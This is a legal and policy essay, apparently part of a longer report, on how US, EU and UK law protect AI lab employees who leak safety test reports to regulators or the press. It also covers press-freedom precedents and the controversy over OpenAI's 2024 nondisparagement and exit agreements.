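### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

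Sarbanes-Oxley has covered Google and Meta for years, and Anthropic since it went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The Act doesn't protect the engineer for reporting a danger as such. But if the lab tells shareholders in a quarterly report that its safeguards blocked every attack, and the engineer reasonably believes that this is securities fraud, the Act protects the engineer for reporting it to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It covers employees in every department, whereas SB 53 protects only those who handle catastrophic risks.

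The engineer would first complain to OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace-safety regulator, which also handles these cases. If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days, the engineer can go to federal court. Tides and Neumann waited more than nine months before OSHA acknowledged their right to do so.

Another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, offers larger remedies, including double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who has told only a manager would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

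Some securities law applied to labs before they listed their shares. Theranos never listed its shares, and a jury still convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding its investors. A listing mainly adds the protection against retaliation and regular official statements to investors, which the engineer can compare with the test report. These statements also help a reporter, for the same reason that Boeing's safety analysis helped Dominic Gates, but an engineer who points out a discrepancy to the reporter has no more protection than before the listing.

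### When European law protects a public disclosure

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects disclosures to the press under the conditions in its Article 15. Ordinarily, an insider first reports to an authority, either directly or after reporting inside the company. If nobody takes appropriate action within the time limit, which is normally three months but sometimes six for an authority, the insider may go public.

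An insider may skip those steps if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because somebody may destroy evidence or because officials are involved in the breach.

The Directive also treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the insider meets its conditions and had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A contract cannot waive these rights. The Directive covers contractors and former workers as well as current employees.

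The Directive covers only breaches of the EU laws it lists. Article 87 of the AI Act added that Act to the list, with effect from 2 August 2026. Before then, an insider at a lab had to show that the problem broke another law on the list, such as one on product safety or data protection. The Directive still requires a breach, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that released a model with safeguards it knew were useless would probably be in breach. The definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

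An engineer in a lab's Paris office could therefore send the test report to the AI Office, wait three months and, if nothing happened, take it to a newspaper. An engineer in San Francisco would have much more trouble relying on the Directive, because national laws put it into effect and a French court has little power over a dismissal in California. The American trade-secret immunity covers reports to federal, state and local officials, so it doesn't clearly cover a report to Brussels.

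British law, which matters for staff at Google DeepMind in London, covers a broader range of subjects. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful. To be protected when telling a reporter, the worker must reasonably believe the claim is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. The worker must normally also have told the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal then considers whether going to the press was reasonable in the circumstances. The rules are looser if the failure is exceptionally serious.

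### What Congress has proposed

The US has no federal law specifically for whistleblowers at AI labs. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a version in the House. The bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and employees could not sign away its protections in a contract.

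This is the standard for federal employees, and it is much lower than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would cover Bullock and Arnold's case of cyberattacks that cost tens of millions. But it protects only disclosures to managers and officials, so a private employee who told a reporter about the same danger would still have no protection.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes where the proposals stood in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as a priority. The amendment also covers contractors. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's version the strongest of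 these proposals and welcome its ban on agreements that would force employees into private arbitration.

In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the Grassley bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support in both parties and no vocal opposition. More than a year later, Congress was still deadlocked. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that in late September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The defence bill may be the better prospect, because Congress usually finishes it in December.

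Congress could also remove protections. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House proposal, which GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described as overriding state laws on AI development. SB 53 yields to federal law where they conflict, so an override could suspend its rules on safety statements and perhaps its whistleblower sections.

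Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it is a general employment law rather than an AI law. But it protects only reports of illegal conduct. If SB 53 no longer made it illegal to misdescribe catastrophic risks, the engineer would again have to find another law that the false summary had broken. Whether insiders would lose more than they gained depends on the wording of the override and on whether a federal protection passes with it.

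### The case for protecting disclosures to the press

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI labs for four commitments. A lab should not use contracts or the threat of lost pay to stop criticism about risks. It should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It should let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets. Finally, it should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

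The letter asked companies to act voluntarily, and it did not ask for a general right to leak. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. California law now meets part of their request. Large labs must have an anonymous internal channel, and covered staff can go to the attorney general, but the law doesn't require a channel to independent experts.

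Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI policy, takes a narrower view. Commenting on the OpenAI dismissals in October 2026, he noted that California protects reports to the government and inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He took no position on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers. The quoted remarks don't explain why protection should be limited, but his earlier article with Mackenzie Arnold cites the danger to trade secrets.

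#### Dangers that no law forbids

The letter's signatories objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold agree, pointing out that when the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal, and that courts took years to settle the question for its successors. An employee who finds a new danger in an AI model shouldn't have to wait that long for protection. Bommasani and colleagues also counted clear whistleblower protections among the main ways to make labs more transparent.

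This is a strong argument for letting insiders report lawful dangers, but a weaker one for letting them report to the press, because Congress could protect the same warning to an official by passing the Grassley bill. The signatories' best reply is that an official may have no power over a lawful danger. The SEC, for example, could not make Facebook change how Instagram worked. Publicity may then be the only pressure available, and it sometimes works. As Sayidali and colleagues note, OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements in 2024 after press coverage, when the law offered its staff little help.

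#### Agencies that don't respond

Protecting only reports to officials makes sense if officials act on them, and their record in other industries is mixed. Tyler Shultz's complaint about Theranos reached the federal regulator in 2014, apparently without much effect. The FAA had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing. But Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, so at least one agency makes considerable use of tips.

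The SEC has had decades to build up staff who can read a company's accounts. The offices that would receive a warning about an AI model are newer to this work, and few officials anywhere can judge whether a test of the model's hacking ability was sound. This shortage of expertise makes agencies more likely to respond slowly or wrongly, and reporters more likely to get the engineering wrong, as happened with the Audi 5000. It is a reason to have a second channel when the first one fails, though it doesn't clearly favour the press over the agencies.

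#### Trade secrets

Bullock and Arnold warn that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees take valuable secrets to competitors without punishment. The worry is reasonable, because a lab's training methods may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a court cannot make them secret again after a newspaper has printed them. An official who receives the same information can keep it confidential.

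Katyal (2026) puts more weight on the harm secrecy does. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, argues that companies can use their ownership of algorithms to avoid scrutiny, and that whistleblower protection could help counter this. The article is mainly about discrimination by algorithms, but the same conflict arises when a lab treats a safety test as a trade secret.

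A law can protect insiders who reveal dangers fairly well without also protecting those who sell trade secrets. The European Directive excuses the disclosure of a secret only where the insider had reason to think it necessary to reveal a breach, and British law excludes people who act for personal gain. Neither would help an employee who sold a training method to a rival. A test report that reveals both the danger and the method is a harder case. An engineer could give a reporter the result and leave out the method, but the reporter would then find the claim harder to check.

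#### Dangerous details

Some test reports could help an attacker. If the engineer's report includes the commands the model used to break into the network, a newspaper that published the report would also be giving those commands to criminals. Publishing a report on biological weapons could do far more harm. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping employees' reports out of the public records, saying they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

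Reporters often leave out such details, but that only partly answers the objection. Once the engineer hands over the document, they no longer control it, and a newsroom may have weaker computer security than a government agency. A law could reasonably protect an engineer who tells a reporter that the safeguards failed, but not one who hands over a working attack. The British test of whether a disclosure was reasonable already allows that distinction, but the engineer learns whether a tribunal considers the disclosure reasonable only after making it.

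#### Trust inside safety teams

Safety researchers need access to a lab's most sensitive systems, and managers may restrict that access if they fear leaks. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI described the October dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", while the researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Both risks are plausible, and staff who fear dismissal may also write down less of what they find.

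After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook limited employees' access to one another's research, which supports the first worry. But American law gave her no protection for going to the Wall Street Journal. Companies restrict access in response to leaks, whether or not the law protects the leakers. Legal protection would make this problem worse only if it led to many more leaks, and the evidence doesn't show how many more a conditional rule would produce.

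#### A possible compromise

The trade-secret and safety objections are weaker for an outside safety group than for a newspaper. A group can promise to keep a document confidential, has the expertise to judge the test, and doesn't need to publish anything to be useful. A law could name approved groups and bind them to secrecy, which would give the Right to Warn signatories their independent channel and address much of the trade-secret concern. Without approval and a duty of secrecy, "safety group" could mean almost anyone, including people with ties to a competitor, so Bullock's caution seems right in that case.

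For disclosures to the press, the European approach looks better than a general right to leak or no protection at all. Most warnings go to officials first, and officials have a reason to respond because the insider may go public if they don't. British employers have operated under a broadly similar rule since 1999. The European rule has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it works at AI labs.

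The waiting period would be the hardest part to get right for AI. Three months is short for an agency that has to understand an unfamiliar model, but a lab can release a new model in that time, and the model in the engineer's report is already on sale. The engineer would probably have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and would have to decide whether the danger was imminent before any court had ruled on what "imminent" means for an AI model.

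## What the law protects when a reporter publishes

Suppose the engineer has given the test report to a reporter, who has corroborated it and is ready to publish. The lab learns of the story when the reporter asks for comment, perhaps two days before it runs. The lab can ask a judge to forbid publication, sue the newspaper afterwards, or try to make the reporter name the source. It can also pursue the engineer instead of the newspaper.

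### An order against publication

American courts rarely issue prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing a classified study of the Vietnam War while it was still being fought. A company that wants to protect its commercial secrets will find it hard to show a greater need than the government did in that case.

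Ford tried this in 1999 in *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane*, and the facts of that case, heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, resemble the engineer's case. Robert Lane, a student, ran a website about Ford. Anonymous people, probably current and former employees, mailed him internal documents or left them at his house or truck. He published material on quality problems with a Mustang engine and a memo on Ford's emissions strategy. When Ford said it would sue, he put about 40 more documents online. He knew that Ford's employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

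Judge Nancy Edmunds found substantial evidence that Lane had broken Michigan's trade-secret law, and it troubled her that he might have used the documents to extort favours from Ford. She still refused to forbid publication, and Ford did not appeal. An appeals court had already let Business Week publish sealed papers from a lawsuit between Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust, ruling that to block publication, a company has to show that it threatens "an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment itself".

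Even so, Lane could not lawfully publish Ford's documents for almost two weeks, because the judge had granted a temporary order while she considered the case, CBS News' *Ford Wins Internet Suit* reported. Judges also sometimes agree to block publication. In 1996 one restrained a trade newsletter that had reported Adidas's plans to change its running shoes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal aid group for journalists.

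A lab would have a better chance in California because of the state supreme court's decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program that unscrambled DVDs, and the film industry's licensing body said the program contained its trade secrets. The court assumed that it did and held that, on that assumption, an order to take the program down was constitutional because it protected property and didn't target anyone's opinion. The court also considered the code a matter of "purely private concern", since it added nothing to public debate about copying films.

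The court called its own decision "quite limited" (Stanford CIS, 2003) and sent the case back to have the claim checked. In 2004 a lower court found that the claim was not sound and threw out the order, because the program had already spread so widely that it was no longer secret.

A newspaper could distinguish the test report from Bunner's code fairly easily, because whether an AI model's safeguards work is a public matter. That argument covers the finding that the safeguards failed, but it is weaker for the exact commands the model used or details of how the lab trained it. Publishing the finding with a short extract to prove it would be safer than posting the whole document. It would also carry less risk of a copyright claim like the one Lane did not contest.

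### Damages after publication

The lab could sue for libel, but only if the story is false. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must also prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. A well-known lab would very probably count as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its models. A reporter who misreads the test report in good faith may therefore win, although the lawsuit could still be expensive.

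If the story is true, the lab would complain that the newspaper used a document the source had no right to hand over. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Somebody had illegally recorded a mobile-phone call between two officials of a teachers' union in Pennsylvania, one of whom talked about blowing up the front porches of school-board members. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, received the tape and played it on air. The officials sued under laws against disclosing intercepted calls.

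Vopper won six to three. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press lists three facts behind the ruling: the media had neither made nor encouraged the recording, the subject was of public concern, and the conversation was about a proposed wrongful act. A reporter who receives the test report without helping to copy it meets the first condition, and the report's subject meets the second. The third is less certain, but a false public summary of the test might meet it.

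But the majority expressly declined to decide whether the same rule covers trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately that they were ruling narrowly, partly because the call had contained a threat of violence. State trade-secret laws often cover anyone who publishes a secret knowing that an employee broke a promise by revealing it, as Michigan's did in Lane's case. A newspaper that published the test report would therefore have a strong constitutional defence, but no Supreme Court ruling settles the matter.

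A small publisher may not be able to wait for a court to rule. In 2005 Apple sued Think Secret, a website that had published details of unreleased products. The two sides settled in 2007, and the site closed without naming its sources.

### CBS and Jeffrey Wigand

A lab could also sue over how the reporter got the document, by claiming tortious interference, which means knowing about a contract and improperly causing someone to break it. The engineer has promised to keep the lab's secrets, so the lab might argue that the reporter induced a breach by asking for the test report. Unlike in a libel case, the truth of the story is no defence.

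Fear of such a claim stopped CBS from broadcasting a major interview with Jeffrey Wigand, the former head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company had dismissed him in 1993. In August 1995 he told Mike Wallace of 60 Minutes that the company knew nicotine was addictive, although its chief executive had testified to Congress that he believed it was not. He also said that the company had kept using an additive in pipe tobacco after he warned that the additive might cause cancer.

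CBS's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson could sue for billions of dollars, and the network held the interview back. On 12 November 1995 it broadcast a version of the programme without it. The New York Times had already reported the decision, and the New York Daily News soon identified Wigand. At the end of November he testified under oath in Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The Wall Street Journal published that testimony on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

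CBS had some reason to worry. In 1985 a Texas jury had ordered the oil company Texaco to pay more than $10 billion for interfering with a rival's merger agreement. In 1991 the Supreme Court held, in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, that reporters must obey general laws such as those that enforce promises. CBS had also paid Wigand as a consultant on an earlier story and had agreed to cover his costs if Brown & Williamson sued him for libel. The company could have told a jury that CBS had used both to induce him to talk.

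Even so, CBS probably overestimated the risk. Brown & Williamson would have had to show that the interference was improper, and judges weigh the public interest in deciding this. They are also reluctant to enforce a contract that hides a danger to health. To win billions, the company would have had to argue that CBS owed it damages for letting the public learn the truth about cigarettes. A later case suggests how a court might have reacted. ABC reporters took jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion under false pretences to film how it handled meat, and a jury awarded the chain $5.5 million. In 1999 an appeals court cut the award to $2, largely because Food Lion could not recover damages for harm caused by the broadcast without proving libel.

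Brown & Williamson never sued CBS, but that is only limited evidence of what the law protects. By February 1996 the Wall Street Journal had already published much of what Wigand knew, so the company would have struggled to blame CBS for the damage.

The network also had business reasons for caution. Its sale to Westinghouse was about to close, and a huge lawsuit could have disrupted it. Laurence Tisch, who ran CBS, also helped run the company that owned Lorillard, another cigarette maker. Nobody has shown that these interests determined the network's decision, but a newsroom whose owner had invested in an AI lab could face similar suspicions.

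Ford made the same kind of claim against Lane. Lane agreed to an order not to solicit secrets from Ford's employees, so the judge never had to rule on whether the First Amendment allowed such an order. Reporters are safest accepting documents that a source offers unasked, but those who investigate companies usually have to ask, and courts have seldom treated asking as a wrong in itself.

### The demand for a name

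The lab may care more about who leaked the report than about the newspaper. In 2004, two websites, PowerPage and Apple Insider, revealed an unreleased Apple device for recording music. Some of the details they published matched slides marked "Apple Need-to-Know Confidential". Apple sued the unknown leakers rather than the websites, and to identify them it got a judge's permission to demand documents from both websites and from PowerPage's email provider.

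The trial judge sided with Apple, saying that "an interested public is not the same as the public interest". The California Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) on three grounds. A federal law on stored communications bars email providers from handing over the contents of messages in a civil lawsuit. California's shield law protects reporters from being held in contempt for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished material. The state's courts also recognise a constitutional privilege, which Apple had not overcome.

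That privilege is conditional. A judge considers whether the reporter is a party, how much the information matters to the case, whether the company has tried every other way to get it, how important confidentiality is, and how strong the company's claim looks. Apple lost partly because it had not done enough to find the leaker among its own staff.

The ruling would help a reporter with the engineer's test report, since the court protected even the details of a music accessory. But California's shield has several gaps:

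- It prevents only punishment for contempt. If the lab sues the newspaper itself and the newspaper won't name its source, a judge can penalise it in other ways, for instance by treating a disputed point as proved.
- A criminal defendant who needs the information for a fair trial can sometimes get it.
- It does not bind a federal court that is hearing a federal claim. A lab that sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act would face only the privilege that federal judges have developed, which is less certain.
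- It covers people who work for newspapers, broadcasters and similar publications. The appeals court included news websites, but a researcher who posts a leaked document on social media once may not qualify.

### When the federal government wants the source

Federal prosecutors can demand a source's name through a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment gives reporters no general right to refuse. Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter, had watched two people make hashish and had promised not to identify them. Justice Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote but added that judges should still protect reporters from harassment and weigh each demand on its facts. Lower courts have relied on his opinion to give reporters a limited privilege, mostly in civil cases.

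Nearly every state now gives reporters some protection, but Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The PRESS Act would have barred federal agencies and courts from forcing reporters, or their phone and internet providers, to reveal sources, with narrow exceptions. It passed the House unanimously, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it in December 2024 at Donald Trump's urging, according to Kennedy in *PRESS Act*. In November 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* still urged Congress to pass it.

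Reporters therefore rely on the Justice Department to restrain itself. Under President Biden, its rules mostly barred prosecutors from demanding reporters' records. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, pointed out that a new administration could drop those rules because Congress had never enacted them. The Attorney General dropped them in April 2025, in the Department of Justice's *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025).

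The replacement policy, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy regarding obtaining information*, normally requires the Attorney General to approve a subpoena to a reporter. Prosecutors should first make all reasonable attempts to get the information elsewhere, and the demand should be narrow. After they receive records from a phone company, they can wait up to 90 days to tell the reporter. By their own terms, the rules give nobody a right to enforce them in court.

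In July 2026, a judge in effect enforced them anyway. Prosecutors had subpoenaed three New York Times reporters over articles about the security of the president's new aircraft, two days after the first article appeared, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). Judge Arun Subramanian told the prosecutors that a subpoena should be the last step in an investigation, and they withdrew all three. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had recently withdrawn similar demands to reporters at the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and that the leak investigation continues.

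Prosecutors can also seek a reporter's records from a company instead of from the reporter. In another leak case, they obtained an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over records on a group of journalists. *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that the order covered 18 months, in which those journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. On 10 November 2026, an appeals court unanimously found the order far too broad because it would expose every confidential source who had used the site to talk to them. The judges told the lower court to narrow the order but refused LinkedIn's request to cancel it. *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) called the ruling "a big deal" and reported that Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist,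 was still fighting a subpoena for his sources.

These investigations all concerned government secrets. A lab cannot summon a grand jury, so it would have to persuade prosecutors that the engineer had committed a crime such as theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors would be more likely to act if the test report contained classified information, for example from a test of the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. But insiders at AI labs can also be caught up in an unrelated investigation. An engineer who had written to one of those journalists on LinkedIn about a failed safety test would have appeared in the records too.

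### Abusive suits and European law

A company can sue a newspaper knowing that it will probably lose, just to make the reporting expensive. Lawyers call this a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, 40 states and Washington, D.C., have laws against such suits. There is no federal law against them.

California's law lets a newspaper ask a judge to dismiss a company's lawsuit at the start. The newspaper shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, and the company must then show that it has some prospect of winning. Until the judge rules, the company usually cannot demand the newspaper's internal documents, and if the judge dismisses the suit, the company pays the newspaper's legal fees. A lab could avoid much of this by bringing a federal trade-secret claim, because federal courts in California do not apply the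 state law to federal claims.

European law gives the press more explicit protection against trade-secret claims. Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a claim if the defendant obtained, used or disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media. It also protects anyone who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. A newspaper in Paris could rely on either provision to publish the test report, and the engineer might be able to rely on the second. National courts still decide how far freedom of expression extends in each case, so a newspaper cannot be certain in advance that it is protected.

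The EU also adopted a directive against abusive lawsuits in 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 7 May 2026. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element. Courts can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early and make the claimant pay the costs. They must refuse to enforce a judgment from an abusive lawsuit outside the EU, which would matter if a lab sued a French newspaper in California.

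### The lab's easier target

The lab would find it much easier to pursue the engineer alone. Judge Edmunds ruled for Lane "in the absence of a confidentiality agreement or fiduciary duty" between him and Ford. The engineer has signed such an agreement, so a court could order the engineer to keep quiet while the newspaper stays free to print the story. When Brown & Williamson sued Wigand in Kentucky, a judge forbade him to reveal the company's secrets, and he risked jail by testifying in Mississippi. The company's investigators also compiled a 500-page dossier attacking his character. The company dropped the lawsuit only in 1997, as part of a wider tobacco settlement.

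If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the federal trade-secret law also lets a court raise the total award to as much as three times the ordinary damages. Few engineers have a newspaper's lawyers or insurance. An early motion under California's law against abusive suits would help the engineer less than the newspaper, because the lab could rely on a signed contract. Winning in court might not save the engineer's job, since protection from retaliation seldom covers talking to the press.

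There is a reasonable argument for treating the newspaper and its source differently. The newspaper never promised the lab anything, and if courts could stop it from publishing whenever a source had broken a promise, companies could use contracts to keep almost any danger secret. Punishing only the source lets the public have the information while companies can still enforce their agreements. But the newspaper depends on someone being willing to hand over the information, and the law leaves that person with most of the risk.

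European courts have gone further in protecting the source. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The Luxembourg courts acquitted the journalist but fined Halet €1,000. The tax arrangements were lawful, but in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the fine had violated Halet's freedom of expression, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC.

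An American reporter can promise anonymity to an engineer who leaks a lab's test report, and can usually keep that promise in a dispute with a private company. But the California privilege that protects the reporter also gives the lab a reason to investigate its own employees first, because a judge will ask whether it has tried to find the leaker some other way. If the lab's logs show that only six people opened the report, it can question all six without asking the newspaper for anything.

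## What labs' contracts, policies and dismissals do to potential sources

A lab can discourage sources long before it searches its logs for a leaker. An engineer who considers calling a reporter will first think about the contract they signed and what happened to the last colleague who took information outside. Outsiders know more about OpenAI's practices than about other labs' because its exit papers leaked in 2024 and researchers it dismissed have told their side in public.

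### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling future, more powerful models, resigned within hours of each other. Several other safety researchers had left in the preceding months, and most had said little about why. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, explained part of the silence. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, and Willison (2024) reproduced her description of its terms:

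- Former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
- They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
- If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company that they had already earned. It was probably worth millions of dollars.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made the story hard to report, because any signatory who confirmed to Piper that it existed would have broken it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April, could speak more freely because he had refused to sign. He had already written on an internet forum that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. A copy of the agreement came much closer than his account to showing that OpenAI treated all departing employees this way.

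OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." A day after the article, Sam Altman conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that he was embarrassed and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

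Piper's second article, on 22 May, compared that apology with the company's documents. A separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to the passage that mhlakhani (2024) reproduces. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's came with the lifelong ban on criticism. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and the head of personnel had signed the letter, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that managed staff equity. Those papers gave OpenAI very broad power to take equity back.

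The signatures are weaker evidence that Altman knew than Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* suggested, since chief executives sign many long documents written by their lawyers. The case against Kwon is stronger, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language. In a message to staff that also leaked, Kwon took the blame for the delay and wrote that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. So by his own account, OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the people who had signed.

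The papers also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another former employee hired a lawyer and held out, and OpenAI then warned that people who did not sign might be shut out of future share sales. This threat was serious because OpenAI's equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could turn it into money only when the company arranged a sale.

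Vox called the threat to vested equity fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to an extract in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). A California employment lawyer told Piper it was "egregious and unusual". It may also have been unenforceable, because a contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned.

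Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI began writing to former employees to release them from their nondisparagement obligations and confirm that they would keep their equity. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In early June several former employees, including Kokotajlo, signed the *Right to Warn* letter.

This fault was unusually easy to prove. Anyone could read the contract, the company admitted it was genuine, and nobody had to run or understand a model. It also helped that the people affected had a financial reason to want the story out, which is not true of most safety failures.

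Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also contained nondisparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed this in an online discussion in July 2024. He said that the company had started removing the clauses and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity, but the clauses became public only after an outsider wrote that he believed they existed.

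### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They cited Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports to the agency. According to their letter, the agreements banned criticism of OpenAI, with no exception for reports to the SEC. They wrote that staff also had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up government whistleblower rewards.

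OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its exit papers. Removing them would not necessarily have been a defence, because the SEC can punish a company for past wording even if nobody can identify anyone it silenced. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage business $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the agency.

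No penalty against OpenAI over the complaint appears to have become public. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, since the SEC investigates in private and often closes cases without an announcement. The complaint had a more visible effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy, wrote to Altman in August 2024 asking for proof that the agreements had changed, and nine months later he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

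Even a complete victory would have done little for reporters, because OpenAI could have complied with the rule by adding one sentence to its contracts exempting reports to the SEC.

### What the labs' policies allow

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed out shortly after Piper's articles that staff already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". In October 2024 the company published its Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can report to a manager, the personnel or legal departments, or the hotline, and the policy confirms that company agreements do not stop them from going to government agencies. It gives no such assurance about giving confidential information to a reporter.

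Anthropic put its commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously tell a designated officer that the company has broken the policy, and complaints about that officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use nondisparagement clauses that would discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns", and not to keep any nondisparagement clause secret. A former employee could therefore tell a newspaper that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak, but handing over an unpublished test report as proof would break a confidentiality agreement.

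Google's general code of conduct encourages employees to report wrongdoing internally, but forbids them to discuss the company with the press unless the communications department has authorised it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, encourages labs to go a little further. It lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company, which include making the whistleblower policy easy for staff to find, for instance by publishing it, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these passages, and Meta refused to sign.

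No representative survey seems to show whether lab staff know about or trust these channels. The Code of Practice mentions anonymous staff surveys as another good sign, so some labs may have asked their staff, but they have not made any answers widely known.

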